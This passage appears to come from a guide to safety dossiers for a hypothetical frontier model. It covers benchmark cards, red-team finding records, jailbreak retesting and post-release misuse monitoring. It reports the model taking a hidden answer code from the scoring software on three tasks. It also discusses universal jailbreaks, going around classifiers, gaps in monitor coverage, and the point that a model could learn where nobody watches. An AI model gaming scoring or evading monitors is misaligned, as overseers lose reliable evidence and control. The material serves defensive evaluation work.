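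The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project despite the similar name, is a public collection of results from many developers and outside evaluators. Software gathers the results and attaches information about each benchmark. Four signals on every record show whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who ran the test, and whether its score is comparable with others. For instance, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent, which a reader who found only one of the scores would not know.

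Evaluation Cards also lets readers trace a headline score down through five levels: benchmark family, composite, single benchmark, split and metric. A composite combines several benchmarks, and a split is part of a benchmark, such as the questions in one language. This prevents the common error of quoting the average for a whole family as if it described one skill.

| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
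|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One benchmark test within a model report | All evaluations of one model | Published results for many models |
| Who supplies the content | Developer or evaluator | Developer | Mostly software, from existing sources |
| Treatment of gaps | Lower grade | "N.A" | Visible gap, with no pass mark |
| Best use in a dossier | Checklist for the content of each card | One-page index of the results | Path from a headline score to its parts |

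STREAM and Evaluation Cards handle incomplete information differently. STREAM sets a minimum for each criterion and gives a report no credit on any criterion where it falls short. Evaluation Cards accepts partial records, fills in what its software can find and shows readers the rest as missing. The EvalEval Coalition treats every published evaluation as a claim, and every undisclosed detail as a claim the evaluator chose not to make.

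### What two audits found

Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three graders worked separately, and then all three discussed the grades. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the grades. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and 8 of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included providing a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating concretely what evidence would have overturned the conclusions.

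The total is probably 23 because some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives. A test normally has either human or automated graders, and either has or lacks a human baseline, so at most 23 criteria apply to it.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to it. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. Typical reports were probably worse, since Reed and colleagues chose ones that were unusually detailed for the time. But the developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and all three graders had helped to write the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so their grades are best read as a record of practice in early 2025.

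The audit behind Evaluation Cards is newer and much larger, but it checks far less about each result. The coalition's June 2026 snapshot gives a total of 101,955 results, which matches the detailed account of the audit, although a total of 101,843 is also in circulation. The auditors sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and looked for the basic settings needed to repeat each test. These were the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also looked for a plan and limits for the run.

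At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5 percent of the combinations. The auditors also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' contained 16.6 percent on average.

Developers may have recorded the missing settings in a paper or log that the software never collected, since it takes many of its results from public leaderboards. But someone who starts from the published score still can't repeat the test without finding those settings.

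Software can copy a test's settings onto the card, but it is less reliable at working out what a benchmark measures. The software behind Evaluation Cards correctly matched 98.3 percent of model names but only 77.4 percent of benchmark names in a hand check of 200 of each. Its completeness scores also depend heavily on whether a benchmark has an automatic description. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93 percent and the others 11 percent, a difference that has little to do with how carefully anyone ran the tests.

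The dossier should follow STREAM and require a minimum amount of information about the developer's own tests, because the team can still record whatever is missing. It should accept partial records from outsiders, but the team should not use an incomplete card to support a claim of safety. If an outside researcher reports that M broke into a realistic office network but omits the settings, the team should take the report seriously and try to reproduce the result. The team would learn almost nothing from a report of failure without the settings, since a very low token limit might have caused the failure.

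The team should also avoid adding STREAM's grades into a total score for each card, because a card could satisfy 22 of 23 criteria and still be nearly useless if it doesn't identify the model version.

### The card for Model M's entry benchmark

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C1.2: without safeguards, the model does not materially raise a novice's chance of getting in |
| What the test measures | Breaking into simulated small-office systems; the tasks are easier than real break-ins. Sample of average difficulty: an office that has not updated its remote-access software |
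| Items | All 150 tasks in the set; open-ended; a guesser would score close to zero |
| Grading | A program checks for a hidden code. A second program searched all 1,395 failed attempts and found no missed break-ins. On 3 tasks M took the code from the scoring software; the team fixed the fault and repeated them |
| Configuration | Copy of checkpoint 9 with refusals trained away; classifiers off; no internet; 10 million tokens per attempt; developer's own evaluators. Link to full record |
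| Result | 24 of 150 solved at least once in ten attempts: 16 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 11.0 to 22.7. Single attempts: 7 percent. With 5 million tokens: 20 of 150 |
| Baseline | 20 people who had just finished a short course in security testing made 300 attempts and succeeded in 30 percent. They had two hours per task, internet access without AI tools, and a bonus for each success |
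| Known flaws | Score may be too low: only two days of new prompts for checkpoint 9, and results were still rising with the token budget. Score may be too high: 30 tasks resemble public exercises. Not tested: deceiving staff by email |
| Interpretation | "This result neither establishes nor refutes C1.2, because the interval extends above the 20 percent threshold." Expires after 12 months or a relevant change to the model. One evaluator wanted another week of elicitation. Time to consider the results: six working days |
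| Raw logs | Links to all 1,500 attempts, both scoring programs and the interval calculation; restricted access |

In the baseline row, M had ten attempts at each task and each person had one. This gives M an advantage, so the comparison is a cautious basis for claiming that M can't do the tasks. It would be misleading in an advertisement claiming that M was half as good as a trained person.

The team can also use the logs to split the result by type of weakness, as Evaluation Cards does. M solved 6 of 60 tasks on web logins, 3 of 40 on file sharing and 15 of 50 on remote access. Its 30 percent on remote access equals the comparison group's average over all the tasks, and an attacker could target only offices with that weakness. However, the team hadn't planned this comparison, and the highest of any three groups is highest partly by chance. With only 50 tasks, the interval for remote access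 runs from about 19 to 44 percent. The cyber evaluation lead, who owns C1.2, should add the remote-access result to the register as an open defeater and commission new remote-access tasks to test it.

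## How do red-team findings become evidence?

Model M's benchmark result did not establish C1, so the release now depends on C2, the claim that the safeguards block enough misuse. Most of the evidence for C2 comes from red-teaming. One confirmed attack can disprove a claim of robustness, but how much a search that finds nothing supports the claim depends on how strong the search was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

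Experts at AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. This one attack was enough to show that the safeguards were not robust in the configuration tested, no matter how many other requests they blocked.

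C2 is a more modest claim, because it says only that the safeguards block "enough" misuse. A method that takes an expert a month and that no novice can copy would not necessarily defeat it. Model M's team therefore writes down what C2 needs before the testers start:

- No finding graded high or critical remains unfixed.
- After the last fix, fresh attempts put the 95 percent upper limit on the attackers' success rate below 1 percent.

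The team chose 1 percent because it leaves an attacker about a 5 percent chance of getting an answer from each account, given the account closures assumed earlier. All figures about M, including these, are invented.

### The finding record

A finding record describes one way past the safeguards. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that creates such records automatically. Each record includes a severity grade, a score for how fully the model complied, the prompt and response, the attack method, tags from published security frameworks, and a link to the whole conversation. Whoever decides on a release also needs to know who could repeat the attack and what the developer did about it.

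M's testers file 11 reports in the first four days. The team groups them by the repair that would stop each one and finds two causes. The number of reports is a poor measure of how weak the safeguards are, since one tester may write up five versions of a fault that another reports once.

| Field | Finding F1 | Finding F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim attacked | C2, at getting in and reaching the records | C2, at getting in |
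| Cause | A classifier lacked context it needed to judge requests | The refusal training and a classifier shared a blind spot |
| Reproducibility | A second tester succeeded in 17 of 20 repeats | 6 of 20 repeats |
| Severity | Critical | High |
| Skill and effort | An expert found it in 5 hours; a novice with written instructions repeated it in 20 minutes | An expert found it in 22 hours; a novice could not repeat it in two days |
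| Configuration | Checkpoint 9 with all release safeguards on | Same |
| Fix | The classifier now receives the missing context | New training examples for the classifier, from a separate source |
| Retest | 0 of 20 repeats and 0 of 60 new variations succeeded | After the first fix, 4 of 60 variations succeeded; after the second, 0 of 60 |
| Remaining exposure | Longer sessions than the testers tried | Related blind spots that nobody has found |

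The platform bases severity on how fully the model complied and what kind of harm the request involved. For a threat from novices, the grade should also depend on how easily someone can copy the attack. M's team grades a finding "critical" if a novice can repeat the attack and the model gives full help at a step where novices usually fail. The grade is "high" if the model gives the same help but only an expert can use the attack, "medium" if the help is partial, and "low" if the answer contains nothing that an ordinary search wouldn't find. The time an expert needed to discover F1 matters less than the 20 minutes a novice needed to copy it, because an attack has to be discovered only once.

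A finding's severity also depends on what the safeguards were blocking. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking requests and route them to an older, weaker model, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers could get much more skilled help than one would expect from Fable 5's ordinary test scores.

The testers and the developer should fill in different parts of the record. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that in ordinary cybersecurity, the red team has to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for the risk it poses, and the host organisation works with the team on a fix. AI red-teaming has not yet shown the same commitment from both sides. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which is about red-teaming company strategy, adds a useful rule: managers may correct factual errors in a finding but may not delete, soften or rewrite it. If M's safeguards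 lead thinks F2 deserves only "medium", that opinion goes beside the testers' grade.

Developers should also record warnings from outsiders. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how, after Fable's public release, concerns about its safeguards reached people through informal channels. A developer can easily lose a warning that arrives this way, and later nobody can tell whether anyone checked it.

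### Does a fix count as evidence?

A fix is weak evidence until someone has tried to get around it. The simplest retest repeats the original attack, but engineers can pass it by blocking that one attack and leaving the cause in place. After the first fix for F2, 4 of 60 variations on the attack still worked. The team had withheld these variations from the engineers who wrote the fix, and would have closed the finding too early without testing them.

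OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both kinds of test for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks found in earlier periods, and then new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack software. The regression tests check whether old faults have returned, and the new rounds are better evidence about whether the improvement extends to attacks OpenAI hadn't seen.

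A fix can also block too much. A classifier that rejected every question about computer security would pass any retest. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting how often safeguards reject harmless prompts, as well as how easily people can bypass them. M's developer had trained checkpoint 9 to refuse fewer legitimate security questions, so if the two fixes undo this, someone will probably want to loosen them after the release. The team measures the refusal rate for legitimate questions before and after the fixes and finds that it rises from 3 to 5 percent. The developer accepts the increase in writing.

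Finally, each fix changes the configuration, so the release engineer has to update the record, and the monitoring lead has to check whether the planted-misuse rehearsals still apply to the new classifier.

### The campaign record

The campaign record covers the search as a whole, including the parts that found nothing. Without it, a reader can't tell a thorough search from a careless one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes useful questions for this record about who the evaluators were, what time, computing power, expertise and access they had, and which risks the exercise may have missed.

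| Field | Model M's campaign |
|---|---|
| Testers | Eight: four specialists in AI safeguards, two network-security testers and two novices |
| Hours | 480 over ten working days, of which 192 came after the last fix |
| Incentives | A daily fee and a bonus for each confirmed finding; nobody holds shares in the developer |
| Instructions | Full text attached; half the testers received the whole threat model and half a single step |
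| Access | All release safeguards on; a full description of them; any jailbreak already published |
| Covered | Finding a target, getting in and reaching the records, in conversation and with tools |
| Not covered | Locking the records and collecting payment; languages other than English; attacks lasting longer than ten days |

The instructions given to testers belong in the record because they affect what the testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Time limits, for example, ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five models while changing only the instructions. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in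 between. Including examples also led to more successful attacks, while defining the harm led to fewer.

The finding about examples and definitions calls for some caution because all the instructions came from five original templates, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a definition from the other differences between templates. It still seems right to conclude, more broadly, that whoever writes the instructions partly decides which harms an exercise can find. Partly for this reason, M's team gave half its testers the whole threat and the other half a single step.

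Incentives matter because testers can fail on purpose or out of boredom. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer pays its contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, lets none of them hold equity, and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. The testers can use whatever a real novice could, including published jailbreaks and a cash budget.

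### Measuring effort

Clymer and colleagues also propose a better measure than the number of failures, a curve for each tester that relates time spent to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. Experts write a representative set of these requests, and each tester tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the model would give without safeguards.

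The developer doesn't close testers' accounts during this test because closures would interrupt it. Instead, it tells testers when it would have closed an account and adds time to their score. A separate group measures how long it takes to get a new account. M's team uses the same arrangement.

The developer can then estimate how many attackers the delay would discourage:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

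Here r is the number of answers the attacker has obtained, Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of days the attacker spends evading the safeguards to get those answers. The functions p_post and p_pre give the chance that the attack succeeds after a given time, with and without safeguards respectively. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

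Suppose a novice needs 20 answers and would make 4 requests a day, so the work takes 5 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 12 days, the work takes 17. If 60 percent of novices would keep going for 5 days but only 10 percent for 17, the safeguards stop five in six of those who would otherwise have got all 20 answers.

This connects red-teaming to the threat much more directly than a block rate does. But Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker needs at least two weeks, and they accept that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. A break-in at a dental practice might need only a handful of answers, so M's team reports the time its testers spent but bases the criterion for C2 on the success rate.

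The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* provides a simpler outline that works for either measure. It has five steps, which fit easily into a dossier:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. For M, this is C2.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out of the service altogether and those that keep the others effective over time.
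3. Document the evidence that they are sufficient. Third parties should gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

The second step is useful because teams often test the model and its classifiers but forget other safeguards, such as M's registration checks and account closures.

### Experts, automation and bounties

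Expert testers can adapt to the system they are testing, so they are the best source of serious new findings. Experts found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. But they are expensive, and a small group may share the same habits. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating an exercise doesn't necessarily widen its coverage if the developer assembles the team in the same way.

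Automated testing covers far more requests than human testers can and can repeat them exactly, so it is good evidence about whether one version is better than another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, leaving other safeguards to stop it. The result is also little evidence about attacks that aren't in the set. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) concludes that automation can cover more of the risks but that human testers are crucial.

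A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. It attracts more varied attackers than a developer could hire, and they earn nothing unless they succeed. But the developer rarely knows how hard anyone tried. If 500 people register for a bounty and nobody reports anything, they may have spent thousands of hours on it or only a few. The developer should therefore ask participants to log their time, or count their attempts from the service's records.

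| Method | What a finding shows | What finding nothing shows | What the record must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A skilled person can get past the safeguards, and how long it took | These people failed in this time | Expertise, hours, instructions and access |
| Automated | A repeatable failure, often with a rate | The safeguards resist this set of attacks | Attack software, version, number of attempts |
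| Bug bounty | At least one outsider can get past the safeguards | Very little without a measure of effort | Rewards, participants, attempts and rules |

Results from different methods are hard to compare. Anthropic reported preventing 96 percent of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), or 99.4 percent with extra safeguards. Fujitsu found that GPT-5 was vulnerable to about 20 percent of tested attacks. VentureBeat took the gap as a sign that Anthropic's models were better protected, while acknowledging that the metrics and attack methods differed. Easier attacks on Anthropic's models could equally explain the gap. A dossier should compare M with another model only if the same testers attacked both in the same way.

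### What 300 failed attempts show

After both fixes, M's testers make 300 fresh attempts, and all of them fail. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

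(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/300. In general, if n attempts all fail, the upper limit is about 3/n, a shortcut called the "rule of three." By the exact formula, 299 failures are the fewest that put the limit below 1 percent, so the team had planned 300.

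The criterion has to specify the formula, because the choice can change the result. This limit is a one-sided 95 percent upper limit. The two-sided Wilson interval that the team used for the benchmark would have had an upper limit of about 1.3 percent, and M would have failed the criterion. The team also can't fix a new fault halfway through and still count the earlier failed attempts, because they came from a different configuration. If attempt 200 had succeeded, the team would have had to restart the count after the fix.

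M meets the criterion, but the 1 percent limit applies only to attempts like those the testers made. If the 300 attempts were small variations on 12 approaches, they might provide little more information than 12 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 22 percent. An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem. The formula applies only if the next attempt is drawn from the same pool, but a real attacker studies what failed and looks for something different. A method the testers never tried could work nine times in ten, even though all 300 attempts failed.

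Three thousand failed attempts of the same kind would lower the upper limit on that method's success rate to 0.1 percent, but the team would still know nothing about the untried method. It would learn more by bringing in testers with different backgrounds for a week. It would still need monitoring to detect new model failures after release.

### Finding the gaps

A total of 300 can hide large gaps, so the team maps the attempts and findings to the steps in the threat model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends borrowing cybersecurity frameworks for this, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. M's threat model has only four steps, so a small table is enough.

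| Step | Attempts in conversation | Attempts with tools | Upper limit for the step | Earlier findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weak organisation | 30 | 10 | 7.2 percent | None |
| Get in | 90 | 70 | 1.9 percent | F1, F2 |
| Reach the valuable records | 80 | 20 | 3.0 percent | F1 |
| Lock the records and collect payment | 0 | 0 | None | Not tested |

No single step has a limit below 1 percent. M still passes because the criterion applied to the total, but the results don't show that the safeguards block 99 percent of misuse at each step. Among the steps the testers tried, finding a target with tools has the least evidence, with ten failures giving a limit of about 26 percent. Novices can already find targets without M, so the small number of attempts to reach the records with tools is probably more serious. Twenty failures at that step give a limit of about 14 percent, and F1 had worked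 there before the fix.

The last row is empty. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* has a scale of evidence that helps describe such a gap, from "documented" and "tested" through "inferred" and "asserted" to "contradicted". C2 is "tested" for the first three steps. For the fourth it is at best "inferred", on the assumption that safeguards that work at one step will work at another. The dossier needs to state that uncertainty.

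How much the gap matters depends on the threat model. With the invented probabilities from earlier, an unaided novice completes the attack 0.45 percent of the time and succeeds at the last step half the time they reach it. Even if M made the last step certain, the overall chance of success would only double, to 0.9 percent. A similar gap at the step of getting in could have raised that chance twentyfold, to 9 percent.

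Doubling the risk is still too much to ignore, and two testers could cover the last step in about two days. The safeguards lead books the testers and limits C2 in the register to the first three steps until they finish. If the release decision comes first, the dossier lead has to accept the gap by name or postpone the decision.

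## What should the monitoring plan measure after release?

The monitoring plan should cover every assumption behind the release that could fail later. For example, Model M's testers failed 300 times in a row to get past its safeguards, but someone could publish a working jailbreak a week after the release. Each assumption needs a signal to watch, a trigger, an owner, a deadline and an action.

The monitoring plan should state who must do what when a warning sign appears. A plan to "watch for new jailbreaks" doesn't require anyone to act on one. M's team writes that if a published jailbreak works on M in at least 2 of 20 attempts, the safeguards lead must block it or switch off M's tools within 24 hours. (All figures about M are invented.) The safeguards lead should be able to do this without anyone's approval, because finding a senior manager on a Sunday could use up much of the 24 hours.

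The deadline for reviewing alerts depends on how quickly the harm could happen. At the assumed rate of four requests a day, a novice could get the handful of answers a break-in requires in little more than a day, so a weekly meeting about alerts would come too late.

### Four kinds of signal

The monitoring plan needs separate signals for misuse, changed capability, safeguard failure and missing data, because a change in the number of misuse alerts can have several causes. If alerts fall by half in a week, attackers may have lost interest or found a method that the classifier misses. An engineer may also have made the classifier less sensitive, or a logging server may have failed. Each cause calls for a different response, and the alert count alone can't distinguish between them.

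The best signals of misuse are reports from victims and conversations that a reviewer has confirmed as malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that the larger risk in hacking is that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, rather than that it will develop exploits at scale. M's team should therefore count both the organisations each account investigates and its requests for attack code, which would help the team notice a novice who targets a thousand charities.

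Only one of the misuse cases in that report involved Anthropic's strongest models. Those models' safeguards may have worked, fewer attackers may have had access to the models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. A low count of detected misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare until the team knows how much its monitoring misses.

Every three months, the team repeats its 150-task benchmark with the best public tools to measure whether new tools have made M more capable. Customer traffic is a poor signal of these gains because few customers are trying to find the limits of M's hacking ability. The team set its safety margin by assuming that M's success rate would rise by half within a year, from 24 tasks to 36. If M solves more than 36, the margin was too small. The release doesn't rely on C1, the claim that M can't materially help a novice, but any safeguard failure would be more harmful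 if M were more capable.

Independent evaluators can help with monitoring after release. Under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code, published by the European Commission, signatories must in most cases give them free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

A safeguard can fail before anyone exploits the failure, so each day the team replays its recorded attacks and any newly published ones on the live service. Missing data is the easiest problem to overlook because it looks the same as a quiet day. When any signal changes sharply, the monitoring lead should check for missing data first, because the check takes only minutes and the other signals depend on complete data.

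### How many alerts can staff read?

Suppose M handles one million conversations a day, and ten of them are malicious. The monitoring classifier flags 90 percent of the malicious conversations and 0.1 percent of the others:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009

Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are for malicious conversations, although the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. If staff can read 500 of the day's 1,009 alerts, chosen at random, they will find on average 9 × 500 ÷ 1,009, or about 4.5, of the ten malicious conversations. Of the 5.5 they miss, the classifier failed to flag one, and the other 4.5 are in alerts that nobody read.

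At five minutes per alert, reading 500 alerts takes about 42 hours, a day's work for seven people who each read for six hours. Reading all of the roughly 1,000 alerts that arrive each day would take 14 people, seven days a week. If the developer keeps unread alerts in the queue and adds no staff, the queue will grow by about 500 a day and reach about 15,000 in a month.

Instead of hiring, the developer could make the classifier stricter, which would raise fewer false alarms but miss more misuse, or add a second filter. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes such a filter in Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use its models. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it lost most of the real alerts. The table assumes a filter for M that cuts false alarms by the same factor and keeps 40 percent of real alerts.

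| Arrangement | Alerts read per day | Malicious conversations found, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 500 | 4.5 |
| Twice the staff | 1,009 | 9 |
| Stricter classifier: 80 percent detection, 0.05 percent false alarms | 500 of 508 | 7.9 |
| Second filter; staff read only what it passes | 9 | 3.6 |
| Second filter; staff read what it passes, then others at random | 500 | 6.3 |

The stricter classifier has a lower detection rate but leads to far more discoveries, because staff can read nearly all its alerts. The second filter saves almost all the work, but staff who read only the alerts it keeps find less than they would by reading at random, so it is more useful for ranking alerts than for discarding them.

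M's team will read alerts in random order for the first month, because it doesn't yet know how well any ranking works on M's traffic. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of the share of alerts in the whole queue that are real. If the team later adopts a ranking, it has to recalculate its triggers, since confirmed cases would rise even if misuse didn't.

Persistent attackers are easier to catch than these figures suggest. If an attacker holds five malicious conversations, staff have about a 95 percent chance of reading at least one alert about that attacker, assuming the classifier's misses are independent. The chance is about 87 percent if the classifier misses every conversation from one attacker in ten.

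### What the arithmetic means for C3

C3 is the claim that monitoring would show in time that C1 or C2 had stopped holding. Suppose a jailbreak spreads and malicious conversations rise from 10 to 100 a day. Total alerts rise only from 1,009 to about 1,090 a day, which could easily be a normal difference between a weekday and a weekend. But the number reviewers confirm rises from about 4.5 to 41 a day, so the trigger should use confirmed cases. The team expects about 31 confirmed cases in a normal week, and if these vary at random, the count should reach 50 less than once in ten years. After the jailbreak spreads, the count for the last seven days would probably pass 50 on the first day.

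If the jailbreak also hides conversations from the classifier, the team could not detect a tenfold rise in misuse from the alert data. With 100 malicious conversations a day and a detection rate of 10 percent, reviewers would confirm about five a day, almost the same as before. The team could discover the rise only through a different signal, such as a post on a public forum or a call from a victim.

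The team can measure the detection rate by sending planted malicious conversations through the live service. Reading unflagged conversations won't work because only about one in a million is malicious, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. In a rehearsal, the team plants 50 malicious conversations and the classifier flags 45, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 79 to 96 percent for the detection rate. Reviewers act on 22 of the 50 within 24 hours.

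The monitoring lead narrows claim C3 to a tenfold rise in misuse of a kind the classifier recognises, which monitoring would show within two days, because the evidence doesn't support a claim that monitoring would catch an individual attacker. The first attackers to use a new jailbreak could finish before anyone acted, so monitoring mainly limits how far the jailbreak spreads.

### When the monitors are off

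All these figures assume that the classifier screens every conversation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers.

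A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so reviewers had no alerts to notice. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful potential uses.

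This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. But Anthropic also concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely. It corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible". Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, but because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

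If a claim about monitoring turns out to be false, the risk estimate should change, even if no harm is known to have occurred. thezvi writes that when someone claims to have got around a classifier, there is a good chance that they literally went around it instead of finding a jailbreak. Red-teaming through the service customers normally use wouldn't find such a route.

Checking for days with no alarms might have found this failure on the first day. The platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, so at M's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a working classifier would raise about 400 false alarms a day. A day without any would show that it was off. Even at one false alarm per 100,000 exchanges, a working classifier would be extremely unlikely to go a week without raising one.

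M's team can only monitor traffic it knows about, so it compares the number of conversations in billing and computing records, which don't depend on the monitoring system, with the number the classifier screened. It does this separately for each route into the service, such as the public API, internal tools and contractor platforms. If contractors produced 1 percent of the traffic and the classifier screened none of it, total coverage could still be 99 percent. The team also sends a planted request through every route each day and checks that it reaches a reviewer.

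Retrospective searches can have the same gap. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access (Anthropic, 2026). The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

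The plan should also measure the time between an event and its discovery. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US House member, criticised the company for leaving an April incident undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office questioned whether Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The incidents happened in tests, not customer conversations, but the criticism applies to any monitoring that finds a problem only after someone else reports one.

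Some developers screen only a sample of their traffic. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic's monitoring of internal use screens 25 percent of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding software and 5 percent of some other tool use. At a 5 percent rate, the monitor has a 64 percent chance of screening at least one of 20 harmful actions. At 0.2 percent, the rate thezvi reports for other internal traffic with tools, the chance is 4 percent.

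thezvi also objects that Anthropic exempts some kinds of activity completely, since a capable model could learn where nobody is watching. Giving every conversation a small random chance of review would remove the completely safe areas, even though it would rarely find rare misuse. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring with a section on its limitations, and other developers should include something similar in their plans.

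### The plan for Model M

The team now has what it needs to fill in the table. Whoever approves the dossier also has to approve this plan.

| Claim and assumption | Signal | Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: M's hacking ability stays within the margin | Benchmark repeated every three months with the best public tools | More than 36 of 150 tasks solved | Cyber evaluation lead | 5 working days | Repeat the office-network tests; tell the safeguards lead that failures would now cost more |
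| C2: No published method gets past the safeguards | Daily replay of recorded and new attacks | At least 2 of 20 attempts succeed | Safeguards lead | 24 hours | Block the method or switch off M's tools |
| C2: Misuse stays rare | Conversations that reviewers confirm as malicious | 50 in any seven days | Safeguards lead | 24 hours | Close the accounts, look for a shared method and pause new registrations |
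| C2: Banned customers can't easily return | Monthly test in which staff try to open a new account after a ban | Anyone succeeds within a day | Safeguards lead | 5 working days | Tighten the registration checks |
| C3: The classifier screens every conversation | Conversations screened, compared with billing records for each route | Below 99.9 percent on any route for an hour | Monitoring lead | 4 hours | Restore screening or close the route; then search the missed conversations |
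| C3: The classifier still recognises misuse | 50 planted conversations each month | Fewer than 40 flagged | Monitoring lead | 2 working days | Retrain the classifier; treat recent misuse counts as unreliable |
| C4: The released configuration is the tested one | Daily comparison of the model's hash, system prompt, tools and classifier settings | Any difference that the tests don't cover | Release engineer | 4 hours | Restore the tested configuration |

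Each deadline starts when the trigger occurs, not when the owner reads about it. Otherwise an owner could meet every deadline by opening messages late.

The table has no row for routes to the harm that are missing from the threat model, because the team can't choose a specific signal for something it hasn't thought of. The best it can do is read a sample of confirmed misuse cases and victims' reports each month and look for steps that the threat model doesn't include. If it finds one, it has to reopen C0, the claim that the release keeps the threat within the stated limit.

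### From the Model Report to an update

The EU Code similarly connects the release decision to monitoring. Under Measure 7.2, point 2, the Model Report includes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Monitoring under Measure 3.5 gathers the information needed to tell whether the risks may have become unacceptable and whether the report needs updating. If one of the conditions in the report occurs, that is a reason to update it under Measure 7.6.

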